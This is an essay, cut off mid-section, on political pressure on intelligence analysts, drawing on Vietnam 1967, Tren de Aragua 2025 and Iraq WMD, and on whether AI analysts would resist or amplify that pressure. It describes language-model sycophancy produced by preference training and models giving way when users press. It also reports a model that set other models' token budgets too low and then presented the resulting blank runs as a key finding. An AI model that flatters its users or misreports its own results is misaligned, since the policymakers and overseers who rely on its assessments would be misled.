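# Would AI Analysts Resist or Amplify Telling Governments What They Want to Hear?

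## What an intelligence analyst does and where AI now does it

Intelligence analysts tell governments what is probably happening abroad and what may happen next. They draw on spies, satellites, intercepted messages, diplomats and a great deal of public material. They write assessments, which are judgments with a stated level of confidence, for policymakers, the leaders and officials who decide what to do. Martin, in *AI and Expertise*, says policymakers delegate observing and interpreting events to an intelligence service because they cannot themselves sit in on another country's deliberations or watch a terrorist group plan an attack.

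Policymakers who delegate analysis depend on work they can rarely check. They often hope for a particular answer, and leaders have long pressed analysts to supply it. Governments now give parts of the analyst's job to language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models tend to agree with whoever is asking. An AI analyst is a language model, alone or as an agent with tools, that drafts or delivers assessments for a government. It might resist a leader's wishes better than a person does, since it has no career to lose, or it might give leaders the answer they want more readily than any person would.

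### How analysts make an assessment

Suppose a minister wants to know whether a neighbouring state will invade a third country within the month. The intelligence service first collects evidence by pointing satellites at the rail yards, listening to officers' calls and questioning its human sources. It will mostly miss what it does not look for, so the minister's question has already shaped the evidence.

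The analyst then has to make sense of the intelligence collected. *Analysing intelligence*, by MI5, Britain's domestic security service, notes that this intelligence often does not show the full picture. In this case the evidence also conflicts, because the tanks have moved up to the border but the field hospitals have not. The analyst judges with moderate confidence that an invasion is likely.

Colleagues and managers then check whether each claim rests on a source and whether the analyst took other explanations seriously. American services call their rules for this "analytic tradecraft standards." Other agencies may object to the assessment. Finally, someone delivers it to the minister on paper or in person, and a briefer who delivers it in person also takes follow-up questions.

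The minister's hopes can influence the assessment at any of these points, without anyone giving an order or lying. An analyst can write "possible" where the evidence supports "likely". A manager can send an unwelcome draft back for more work and approve a welcome one with little scrutiny.

Sherman Kent, the Yale historian who went on to run the CIA's national estimates, argued in *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949) that analysts need guidance from policymakers but must keep enough distance to stay objective. Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis in the 1980s and later the whole agency, argued that analysts should work closely with policymakers, because analysts who don't know what policymakers are dealing with write papers that nobody uses.

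Each had a point, and the problem persists because analysts need contact with their readers to write useful assessments, but also learn from that contact what the readers want to hear. The CIA's effort to regain President Kennedy's attention after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba is a mild example. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Reforming the President’s Daily Brief and Restoring Accountability*, the agency began to put operational reports and gossip about foreign leaders into a rebranded daily "checklist", which a senior analyst took to the White House each morning, standing by to answer questions. Adapting the presentation to the reader in this way is harmless, and probably even good practice. It becomes a problem when analysts adapt their judgments too.

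### Politicization and sycophancy

Politicization means bending an assessment to suit a policy, a leader or an ideology. American law forbids it in principle. In 1992 Congress amended the National Security Act to require analysis that is objective and "independent of political considerations" (Warner, 2019, *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square*). Scholars usually distinguish top-down politicization, which starts with the policymaker, from bottom-up politicization, which starts with the analyst. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because an analyst who shades a report to please the boss may be reacting to pressure or hoping for promotion, and the report looks the same either way.

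Analysts can also bend an assessment away from what the leader wants. Warner's best example is the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. Between 1965 and 1970 the CIA's economic analysts maintained that North Vietnam was not shipping arms through the port, despite growing signs that it was. They changed their position only in mid-1970, when the Cambodian officers who had overthrown Prince Sihanouk showed proof of the shipments. A CIA historian who later interviewed the participants found that some had believed the US military wanted to widen the war into Cambodia and had been determined not to give it an excuse. President Nixon had suspected this and was partly right.

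So an accusation of politicization may be sound, but people can also make it for their own advantage, and Warner complains that scholars have paid little attention to those who do. A recent case shows how hard it can be to tell the difference. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports for falling short of standards of tradecraft and political independence. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, had picked them out of hundreds from the past decade, and an internal review under deputy director Michael Ellis agreed. An outsider would need the reports and the underlying evidence to know whether this removed bias from the record or added it. Anyone testing an AI analyst will face the same difficulty, because somebody has to establish what the unbiased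 answer would have been.

The corresponding fault in AI is sycophancy, a model's tendency to favour the user's stated or implied view at the cost of accuracy or independent judgment. It comes from the way developers build language models, which are programs that predict the next piece of text from the text so far. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of writing, from which it picks up knowledge and fluency. They then use preference training to adjust it towards answers that people, or a model of people's ratings, prefer. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they will favour. Its score then steers the assistant's training. People often favour answers that agree with them, so the assistant can learn to agree.

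The two faults can produce the same sentence, but their causes differ. Human analysts know that leaders can sideline or fire them. As far as anyone can tell, a model doesn't fear such consequences. Any tendency it has to agree with a policymaker exists before the policymaker types anything, so no threat is needed to produce it.

### What AI does in intelligence services now

Two years ago, the publicly known uses of AI in intelligence analysis were modest. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA-built tool that wrote annotated summaries of unclassified and commercially available material and answered questions about it. The CIA's chief technology officer at the time advised treating such models like a "crazy, drunk friend", insightful but prone to making things up.

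The agency has since begun using AI much closer to the work of assessment. On April 9, 2026, Ellis said in a speech that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time and had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. The agency would next add AI "coworkers" to its analytic platforms, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Ellis said that within a decade the agency would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" and officers would manage teams of AI agents.

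It is unclear how much AI did on that first report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as written with no human involvement. Government Executive makes a weaker claim, that AI "was recently used to generate" a report, which leaves open the possibility that an officer chose the question and corrected the draft. The weaker claim is safer to rely on.

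Ellis also promised that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but said in the same sentence that it would help draft key judgments and compare drafts against tradecraft standards. Key judgments are the short conclusions at the top of an assessment, and a busy policymaker may read nothing else. Choosing their wording is a large part of the thinking. Comparing drafts against the standards is the reviewer's job, so the same technology would help both write and review the assessment.

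In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, a speech given in Washington on June 30, 2026, Ratcliffe (2026) said the CIA would take "smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go", because no approach to new technology is risk-free. Buying a new system used to take the agency up to 24 months, plus at least nine more for a security assessment. It now aims to finish most acquisitions within six months, and had made nearly 400 in the latest half-year. Security assessments are not designed to catch flattery, but the shorter schedule also leaves less time for any test that might. Ratcliffe said that "only people can decide which path to follow", which leaves open whether a person or an AI will write the assessment on which the decision rests.

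In May 2026 the US Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

Britain's intelligence services have said more publicly about using AI for collection, sorting and defence than for assessment. In May 2026 the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, said that AI can help spies translate foreign languages and "find needles in haystacks quicker than ever before", SecurityWeek reported. GCHQ has also spent recent months building cyber defences that include AI agents, according to CyberScoop. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for the prime minister and other senior ministers, had already commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) from CETaS, a security research centre at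 the Alan Turing Institute. Its researchers spent seven months among assessment bodies, intelligence agencies and other departments, asking how to present "AI-enriched intelligence" to senior decision-makers without losing rigour or transparency. In the same year *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by the American think tank SCSP and its Australian counterpart ASPI, suggested that the two countries try AI on discrete analytic problems in a shared classified cloud and exchange their test results.

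AI has sped up some steps more than others. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* cites video analysis as an area where the change is already large, and argues that tradecraft now limits performance more than technology does. Some people inside the CIA would replace the traditional cycle. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the agency's journal, proposes a real-time exchange in which collection, analysis and dissemination all happen at once. This would be fast, but it could also remove the pause in which a colleague reads the draft and objects, one of the few points where a service can catch a slanted judgment before it reaches the policymaker.

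### How good current models are at analytic work

No public test measures how well models handle secret intelligence. Work at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, is a reasonable stand-in because its staff also collect evidence, analyse it and write up what they find. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports how six models did on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

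The percentage is the share of items on a human employee's marking sheet that the model's output satisfied. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explained this scoring in *We tried to automate Epoch* when describing an earlier round in October. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. At 65%, a manager would reject the work or send it back. The models did better on clearly defined jobs, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgment.

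In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. This failure would worry any intelligence service, because an analyst who made the same mistake would treat the lack of reports from a broken sensor as evidence that a border was quiet.

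Hong also found in November that models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. That preference is a problem for any plan to have a model check drafts against tradecraft standards. Still, the best score in October was 65%, so if the two rounds are comparable, the best models improved a lot in a month. By then Epoch had dropped one simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. A service that keeps humans in the process because the drafts need fixing may not have that reason for long. These scores also don't show whether a model would change its findings to suit its reader, and a more capable model could be better at writing a persuasive case for the wrong answer.

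### Who is asking, and four questions

A sycophantic model will tend to favour its user's view, so much depends on who the user is. When an AI drafts for a human analyst, the analyst is the user, and the leader's wishes reach the model indirectly, through the way the analyst frames the request. A nervous analyst may get back a well-written draft that repeats his own caution, but he and his reviewers can also notice that the draft is wrong.

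When an AI answers the leader directly, none of that protection remains. The leader's phrasing reveals the answer he hopes for, and no manager reads the reply first. If he dislikes the reply, he can argue with the AI until it gives a different one. The CIA's announced plans use AI for drafting. The Pentagon agreements look closer to direct use, since the White House boasts that they put advanced AI "directly in the hands of our warfighters", who are commanders and troops more than analysts. A single system could easily serve in both roles on the same day.

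Whether AI analysts would resist or amplify the pressure on an assessment is really four questions, and the answers could differ.

- Does the analyst bend unprompted? People soften a judgment because they expect it to be unwelcome. A model may do something similar on picking up a hint of the user's opinion.
- Does it bend when pressed? Here the policymaker has seen the answer and objects, perhaps repeatedly and without offering new evidence.
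- Can someone build it or choose it to bend? A government may control the data an AI analyst sees and the instructions it runs under, and can take its business to another supplier. It has never had quite this much control over the inside of an analyst's head.
- Is the bent answer believed? A leader may discount a courtier's agreement precisely because he knows the courtier wants something. He may not apply the same discount to a computer.

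A good result on one of these can make another worse. A model that never gives way in an argument will also keep any slant its makers have built into it, no matter who tries to correct it, even though such firmness sounds ideal in an analyst.

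## How leaders put pressure on human analysts

Leaders can ignore intelligence they dislike. No law requires a president to read an assessment. In his 2008 thesis, *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, which became the book *Fixing the Facts*, Joshua Rovner asked why a leader would instead go to the trouble of getting an assessment changed and risk a scandal.

Rovner argues that domestic politics leads leaders to put pressure on analysts when two conditions hold at once. The leader has publicly committed himself to a policy, so backing down would make him look weak, and at least one group at home could wreck the policy or end his career. Rovner calls such a group a "critical constituency", and it may be the voters, the leader's own party, the legislature or a single-issue lobby. A leader in this position oversells his case. He presents the threat as more certain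 than it is, and he wants to show that everyone in government who has seen the secret intelligence agrees with him. Support from intelligence agencies is the most persuasive, because outsiders cannot check what the agencies know and tend to think them independent. A cautious assessment with a dissent in a footnote doesn't help him, so he needs both the caution and the dissent removed.

Leaders therefore have the most reason to pressure an agency that people trust, because they have little to gain from corrupting one with no reputation for independence. If the public comes to see an AI analyst as neutral, leaders will have the same motive to pressure it.

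Rovner also predicts that leaders will intervene over particular conclusions when their commitment is firm and the opposition strong, and will otherwise only hint at what they want. Other scholars blame closeness, arguing that analysts who work beside leaders come to share their hopes. Others blame dependence, since agencies need leaders for money and protection. President Nixon is a good counterexample to the closeness explanation. He distrusted the CIA and kept it at a distance, yet in 1969 his administration pressed the agencies for a more alarming account of a new Soviet missile. Rovner has only six cases, all American or British, so his model is better as an explanation of those episodes than as a general law.

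### Four forms of pressure

Julia Curlee's *What They Want to Hear* (2026) divides the pressure into four forms. Curlee is a former CIA analyst who worked on the National Security Council staff under Presidents Biden and Trump, and she is a fierce critic of what the second Trump administration has done to the agencies.

In direct manipulation, someone in authority demands a different conclusion or appoints a person who will supply it. Curlee experienced this in Baghdad in March 2005, when a general who was due to speak to the president within the hour sat down at her laptop, deleted the graph that showed attacks rising and told her to print the rest, which she did. Direct manipulation is the easiest form to prove because it leaves drafts, emails and witnesses, but Curlee thinks it may also be the rarest.

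In indirect politicization, a leader puts pressure on analysts without giving an order. The leader repeatedly asks for the same work, asks questions to which only one answer is useful, or stops inviting certain people to meetings. To an analyst this can feel like ordinary feedback, and one who gives way can tell himself that he was open to persuasion. An investigator later finds only a series of requests, each innocent on its own. Rovner's example is from May 1976, when President Ford was under attack from the right of his party. He let a group of outside hardliners called Team B challenge the agencies' estimate of the Soviet threat, which showed analysts which way to move without anyone having to tell them.

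Cherry-picking bypasses the analysts. The leader publishes the raw report or the single passage that suits him and keeps the dissents classified, as happened before the Iraq war. The analysts may learn of it from the news. They know the public claim differs from the full assessment, but outsiders cannot compare the two until somebody declassifies the assessment.

Leaders retaliate against analysts by firing them, denouncing them by name or revoking their security clearances, which many need to earn a living even after they leave government. Curlee counts 51 former officers who lost their clearances on the first day of the second Trump administration and 37 more people who lost theirs in August 2025. These punishments are easy to document because leaders often want them to be seen, but it is almost impossible to document the warnings that analysts later decide not to write as a result.

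Of the four kinds of pressure, only retaliation depends entirely on the analyst having something to lose. A leader could cherry-pick an AI analyst's output as easily as a person's, and could ask it a loaded question as many times as he liked.

### Vietnam, 1967

By 1967 President Johnson had publicly committed himself to a war of attrition. His administration told Americans that the war would soon reach a "crossover point", after which the enemy would lose men faster than it could replace them. Much of Congress, part of Johnson's party and a large antiwar movement did not believe this. In 1964, when government estimators questioned the case for intervening in Vietnam, Johnson had ignored them. Rovner's explanation is that Johnson had promised nothing specific at that point and hardly anyone opposed him. But the comparison does not rule out closeness between the president and his CIA director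 as the cause, because Johnson had a cold relationship with John McCone, the director in 1964, and a good one with Richard Helms, the director in 1967.

To show that the crossover point was near, the administration needed the order of battle, the count of enemy forces, to fall. The US military command in Saigon put the total at a little under 300,000. In 1966 a CIA analyst named Sam Adams began checking these counts against captured documents. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of December 21* reports that the American count for Phu Yen province was 1,400, while the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, listed 11,000 members. By December Adams believed the national total was about 600,000. He had also noticed that, despite the fighting, the command reported exactly 103,573 guerrillas month after month.

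The quarrel was partly over whom to count. Adams included village militias, many of them lightly armed women and children, because he estimated that part-time fighters laid the booby traps that caused a fifth of American casualties. The command replied that these people were not soldiers. Rovner considers both positions defensible. But in May 1967 the command's own intelligence chief, General Joseph McChristian, also reached a total of about 500,000. McChristian said that the commander, General William Westmoreland, told him that cabling the number to Washington would "create a political bombshell".

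For a few weeks in the summer, a fair solution was available. The CIA's first draft of a formal estimate gave a range of 460,000 to 570,000, while military intelligence in Washington would not go above 296,000. George Carver, who handled Vietnam for Helms, suggested splitting the table into two parts, one for regular troops and guerrillas and the other for militias and political cadres. This way, the command's total came to 431,000 and the CIA's to 491,000. Policymakers could have seen from that table how far apart the two sides were and why.

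The command then backed away. In August its deputy commander, General Creighton Abrams, cabled that "we have been projecting an image of success" and that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from a higher total. Carver took a team to Saigon in September, but the officers there would not discuss any figure above 298,000. He reported to Helms that they were "stonewalling, obviously under orders". Carver's deputy, George Allen, remembered Robert Komer, a Johnson aide who ran the programme to win over the countryside, telling Carver over dinner that the true figure did not matter, because a large one would leak and cause a public disaster.

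Carver gave in within days. The two sides agreed on 249,000, with a separate figure of 85,000 for political cadres and no number for the militias. Harold Ford, who wrote *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* for the CIA, could not establish whether Helms had ordered Carver to give in. Several people recalled a cable with such an order, but Carver denied receiving orders. Helms said in 1992 that Carver already knew he wanted the matter "off the board", whatever the figures. Helms was also arguing with the military and the White House over whether the bombing of North Vietnam was working. He did not want a second dispute, and he gave way on the numbers partly to protect the CIA's judgment on the bombing. An AI analyst would have no reason to make such a trade, but the head of the agency running it still might.

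The finished estimate came out on November 13. Ford gives the total in its opening conclusions as 208,000 at most, nearly 100,000 below the previous year's estimate. Rovner gives 223,000 to 248,000, probably because that range includes supply and administrative troops. Deep in the text, the drafters admitted that the enemy's whole organization was considerably larger. They included no dissenting footnote from the CIA, although footnotes were the normal way to record a serious disagreement. Within days Westmoreland was in Washington telling audiences that the enemy's strength was steadily declining. At the end of January 1968 the communists attacked nearly every major city and town in South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive.

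The White House also applied pettier pressure. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, asked Allen whose side he was on and why he would not join the team. In September Rostow asked for a list of only the positive developments in the war. Allen's office refused to write it, so Helms had another part of the agency do it and attached a note protesting that the list was not a true picture. Rostow removed the note and gave the president the list. Johnson's subordinates pressed analysts over the count on his behalf, but Rovner found no evidence that he personally pressed anyone.

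Not everyone accepts that this was politicization. The political scientist James Wirtz argued that the CIA's methods were weak and that a White House set on a particular number would not have let the argument run for months. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* (2015), he also doubted the CIA's figures because the force that attacked at Tet looked too small to fit them. Local Viet Cong officials may even have inflated some of the captured lists, the CIA's best evidence, to make their superiors think they were meeting recruitment targets. The historian Edwin Moïse finds it "preposterous" to infer from Tet that the command had counted too many fighters. The CIA later defended its treatment of Adams by pointing out how often senior officers had heard him out.

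Rovner replies to Wirtz that an administration looking for accuracy would have accepted the split table. The officers' own admissions are even more damaging. Colonel Gains Hawkins, who ran the command's count, told Allen privately that he agreed with the 500,000 estimate but had to stay under 300,000. Colonel Daniel Graham, who defended the lower figure in Saigon, admitted years later that "of course" he had not believed it, so if the figure was close to the truth, that was luck.

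### Tren de Aragua, 2025

In late January 2025 Stephen Miller, a senior adviser to President Trump, wanted to know whether the Venezuelan government had directed Tren de Aragua, a criminal gang, to invade the United States. Curlee, then the acting head of intelligence programmes at the National Security Council, passed the question to the intelligence agencies. She noticed that it matched, nearly word for word, the condition for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, a wartime law that lets a president remove citizens of a hostile country. Anyone who knew the law could tell that only a yes would support using it.

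The job went to the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts who write on behalf of all the agencies. In late February the council answered that Venezuela was probably not directing the gang. The answer seems to have had no consequences for some weeks. The Washington Examiner's *Intelligence memo disputes Trump claim that Tren de Aragua is coordinating* (2025) recounts that Trump invoked the act anyway on March 15, asserting that the gang operated at the direction, "clandestine or otherwise", of President Nicolás Maduro's regime. On March 20 the New York Times reported the council's finding.

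Four days later Joe Kent asked the council's chairman to "rethink" the assessment by the end of the week. Kent was acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, who oversaw all the intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence. CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* quotes his emails. Kent wanted a version that reflected "basic common sense". He argued that flooding the country with gang members was the act of a hostile nation even if Venezuela's government was not specifically tasking the gang. The council had been asked whether the government was doing so. On April 3 he wrote that the text needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president.

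Emily Harding, who wrote the CSIS analysis, also gives an innocent explanation for the request. More than a month had passed, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had interviewed more detained migrants, and policymakers often ask for a fresh look at old judgments. In her view, such a request becomes pressure when it comes with a preferred outcome, whether someone states that outcome or signals it by mocking an analyst, leaving him out of a meeting or calling him a poor team player. By that standard, the April email is hard to see as an innocent request, if the leaked version is accurate. Gabbard's office called the Times's report on the emails "false and fabricated".

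The council delivered its revised text on April 7. It had softened some of the language and added context but kept its judgment that Maduro's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing the gang's operations in the United States. The council thought Maduro's leadership "probably sometimes tolerates" the gang's presence in Venezuela. It also included a partial dissent from FBI analysts, who agreed with the overall judgment but believed, from interviews with migrants, that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members travel and used them as proxies abroad. Most other agencies had discounted these interviews because detained migrants had an incentive to supply incriminating stories.

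On May 5 the Freedom of the Press Foundation obtained a redacted copy of the memo and shared it with NPR (Michigan Public, 2025). Within days Gabbard had fired the council's acting chair and his deputy, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty*. Her deputy chief of staff called them "Biden holdovers" and said they had been politicizing intelligence. Gabbard also moved the council from CIA headquarters to her own, and a new internal group was to review the council's sensitive assessments before the other agencies saw them. Kent's worry about the memo proved justified in June, when lawyers fighting the deportations asked a federal appeals court to add it to the record (ACLU, *Petitioners-Appellants' Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record*, 2025).

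The timing fits Rovner's model well. The administration seems to have left the assessment alone until the president had invoked the act and a newspaper had made the analysts' disagreement known to his opponents. Rovner does not list courts among his critical constituencies, but judges could undermine this policy. The pressure had arguably begun earlier, though, when the White House framed its question in the terms of the statute, weeks before Trump invoked it. An AI analyst would receive the same framing in its prompt.

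The analysts in this case stood by their conclusions and lost their jobs. Curlee writes that the administration also fired the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's analytic service, over damage assessments that contradicted the president before the 2026 war with Iran. The agency had judged, provisionally and with low confidence, that the American strikes of June 2025 had set back Iran's nuclear programme less than Trump claimed.

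In July 2026 the White House bypassed its intelligence analysts. Trump alleged in a televised address on July 16 that China had interfered in the 2020 election, and a White House task force released a mass of raw reports to support him. Collectors send in raw reports before anyone has weighed them against the rest of the evidence. The agencies had jointly concluded that Beijing did not intend to try to affect the election. Curlee found that one three-page CIA note in the release, on a supposed Communist Party decision in 2018 to defeat Trump, had no date, serial number, originating office or description of sources, while a more equivocal note on Venezuela from the CIA's analysts had all of these. The missing details make the cherry-picking unusually visible, but only to someone who knows what a finished product should look like.

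### When the analysts are the ones accused

The administration describes all this as a correction. Gabbard has talked of restoring objectivity and eliminating bias, and CIA director John Ratcliffe of removing "well-documented politicization" by people who served before him. The complaint has some merit. Ratcliffe's review of the 2016 assessment that Russia had interfered to help Trump found that the agencies wrote it in a rush and involved too few people. They also overrode senior analysts' objections to including the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia. Curlee accepts that these were real problems, but she objects to what came with the review, including a criminal referral of former CIA director John Brennan. She also notes that a bipartisan Senate committee had examined and endorsed the original assessment. Tompkins reports in *Addressing Politicization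 in Intelligence* that the assessment's principal author, now retired, denies that superiors interfered with the Russia findings and calls the review a political move to placate Trump.

In an article for Centrum Balticum, John Gentry, who teaches at the Institute of World Politics, makes the broader charge that Presidents Obama and Biden changed the agencies' culture from within by writing diversity policies into staff ratings and promotions. He argues that analysts absorbed an ideology as a result and people who disagreed kept quiet. His one clear example of an effect on analysis is Obama's preference for the term "violent extremism", which Gentry thinks still biases work on terrorism. He concedes that there is less information about the effect on assessments and that other examples are hard to identify. This is thin evidence for such a large claim. But analysts' own politics can distort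 their work, as the CIA's long refusal to believe in the Sihanoukville arms shipments showed.

A conservative reader could see the Tren de Aragua memo the same way. The American Spectator's *US Intelligence Downplays Maduro Partnership With Tren De Aragua* accused its drafters of playing down the regime's links to the gang and so undermining the president. Richard Betts, in *The Intelligence Community's Politicization*, describes both parties trading such charges, and Curlee credits him with observing that analysts and policymakers often cry politicization when they merely dislike the other side's conclusion. Betts thinks the Trump side's abuses far outweigh the analysts' lapses, but he expects few people to change their minds, because neither party trusts the other's interpretation of the evidence.

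Tompkins, an intelligence official at a federal energy regulator, declines to take sides. He compares politicization to inflation because people who expect it help bring it about. Once readers suspect bias, they can dismiss any unwelcome judgment as biased. He also doubts that there is a clear line between politicized and unpoliticized analysis. The agencies' annual threat assessments have given topics such as climate change and immigration more or less prominence depending on who was in office, and some of this is just agencies answering their readers' questions.

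Rovner's tests for politicization can help judge at least some of these charges. The best proof is a written record of leaders pressing for a particular finding. Without one, he looks for complaints from several independent sources, a sudden departure from normal methods, and a final text that hides uncertainty or dissent. The Vietnam estimate meets all of these tests. In the Tren de Aragua case, the emails document the pressure, but the council kept both its hedges and the FBI's dissent, so the pressure failed to change the judgment. The haste and secrecy of the 2016 assessment were departures from normal practice, which are grounds for suspicion but far from proof.

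These tests would miss Gentry's kind of bias almost completely. If everyone in an office shares an assumption, nobody has to send an email, nobody complains, and analysts keep using their usual methods. A language model that has learned in training to agree with its users would pass the tests for the same reason.

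## Why analysts soften judgments before anyone asks them to

Anticipatory self-censorship means softening or withholding a judgment because the analyst expects it to be unwelcome, even though no one has asked for a change. It may leave no trace, whereas pressure from leaders usually leaves some, even if only a run of oddly similar requests.

An analyst first has to work out what the leader wants to hear, which is rarely difficult. The leader's questions reveal a lot, as the one about Venezuela and Tren de Aragua did. The clearest clue is what happens to colleagues. If a briefer who brings bad news stops getting invitations, the next briefer notices. Curlee argues that once officers have watched colleagues lose their livelihoods over unwelcome conclusions, nobody has to order an agency to keep quiet.

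The analyst then adjusts, usually by a little. Before committing to an unwelcome judgment, he asks for one more source than he would for a welcome one. He moves a finding from the key judgments to page nine, or he writes about something else. Careful analysts do all these things for good reasons too, so an outsider who read every draft might not be able to tell whether the analyst was being cautious or afraid, and the analyst may not be sure himself.

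In Baghdad in 2005, the general deleted Curlee's graph of rising attacks himself, which was direct manipulation, and she complied. If she had left the graph out the night before because she knew he would hate it, that would have been anticipatory self-censorship. The general would then have seen a briefing that showed modest progress and might have believed it, whereas in fact he knew what he had removed. Self-censorship deceives the leader as well as the public, even when the leader would have preferred the truth.

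Leaders can also lead analysts to self-censor by doing something defensible. In 2026, the CIA retracted or revised several reports, including one from January 2015 on pressure against LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and one from July 2020 on how contraceptive shortages during the pandemic threatened economic development. An analyst considering a similar subject now knows that a future director may denounce the report 11 years later. Choosing another subject is safer, whether or not the old reports deserved retraction.

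### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, American intelligence agencies judged in a joint estimate that Saddam Hussein had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them, probably had up to 500 tons of chemical weapons, and was rebuilding a nuclear programme that could produce a bomb within the decade. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no biological stockpile, no mobile weapons plants, no substantial chemical stocks and no attempt to revive the nuclear programme after 1991.

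Two official inquiries asked whether political pressure had produced these errors. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found no evidence that officials had tried to coerce or pressure analysts into changing their judgments on Iraq's weapons. Committee staff had interviewed more than 200 people and read over 30,000 pages of documents. Vice President Dick Cheney had visited the CIA five to eight times from September 2001 to February 2003, which many people suspected was a form of pressure, but analysts who briefed him told the committee that he listened and then asked a lot of questions. The staff also tracked down five people who might have known of improper influence, and none could name an Iraq weapons judgment that had changed because of it.

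The *Case Study* published in 2005 by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush had set up, reached the same conclusion. The analysts all said that political pressure had never made them change a judgment. The CIA's ombudsman for politicization had heard the same in confidential interviews in 2003, although he thought no analysts in the agency's history had worked under more pressure to produce so much for such senior readers.

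These findings deserve a good deal of weight. Many analysts told the commission that they could not see how they could have reached any other conclusion from the evidence they had. Agencies could also record dissent in the classified estimate. In it, the State Department's intelligence bureau did not accept that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and the Air Force's intelligence staff doubted that Iraq's new drones were mainly for spreading chemical or biological agents.

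The commission blamed poor tradecraft and a widely shared assumption that Saddam was hiding weapons. The suspicion was reasonable at first, because he had used chemical weapons before, and after the 1991 Gulf War the agencies had discovered that he was much closer to a nuclear bomb than they had thought. But analysts came, in effect, to demand proof that the weapons did not exist. For example, Iraq had been buying high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies believed were for uranium centrifuges. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts treated Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story, so evidence against their theory seemed to support it.

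Analysts could have made all of these mistakes even if no leader had been involved. But the commission also found that some of them sensed that challenging the conventional view, or even failing to confirm it, would be unwelcome. The senior analyst for the Middle East described a "zeitgeist" formed partly by a growing conviction that war was inevitable. At WINPAC, the CIA's centre for analysing weapons of mass destruction, working-level analysts said that managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus and discouraged those that didn't.

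The Energy Department's nuclear experts thought the tubes were probably for rockets. That removed the main evidence that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme, but the department still agreed that it was. Its analysts said that nobody had pressed them, directly or indirectly. Yet one of them also told the commission that the department "did not want to come out before the war and say" that Iraq wasn't reviving the programme, which is close to a textbook description of anticipatory self-censorship. The commission nevertheless found no politicization, even under the CIA ombudsman's broader definition, which covers officers who manipulate judgments to please policymakers without overt pressure. That finding relied heavily on what analysts said about their own motives, and it is hard to reconcile with the analyst's remark about the department.

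The Senate committee heard something similar from a senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency. He said people generally understood which assessments the Pentagon's civilian leaders would be receptive to, but he could not name an effect on the Iraq analysis when asked. His best example was about Israel. After he said in a briefing that Israeli forces had "assassinated" terrorist leaders, a deputy under secretary told him the word was too sensitive. The analyst brought him articles from three Hebrew journals with the word highlighted, but then chose not to use it again. After another clash, he sent his subordinates to do the briefings.

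The committee was right that this proved nothing about Iraq. But it looked for pressure by asking for specific examples, a method that detects direct pressure much better than self-censorship. When an analyst leaves out a judgment before writing it down, there is no earlier draft to compare, and the only witness is the analyst, who would have to admit to a professional failing. Some people had complained informally to a CIA review team that the constant questioning was a form of pressure, but the team would not give the committee their names.

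The committee's two leaders disagreed publicly about whether analysts had been pressured. Jay Rockefeller, its senior Democrat, complained that the report did not fully explain an "environment of intense pressure", in which top officials had already stated their conclusions forcefully and repeatedly. Pat Roberts, the Republican chairman, replied that there was no evidence of undue pressure on any analyst, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*. They could both be right, because analysts who hear the president's advisers state a conclusion on television know which answer is favored, even if nobody contacts them about it.

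#### How the caveats disappeared

Three days after the classified estimate, the CIA's director published an unclassified version. Its drafters had removed phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess", which turned judgments into statements of fact. The officer in charge told the Senate committee that he had asked for this purely as a matter of style, because he did not know whose name the paper would carry and therefore who "we" would refer to.

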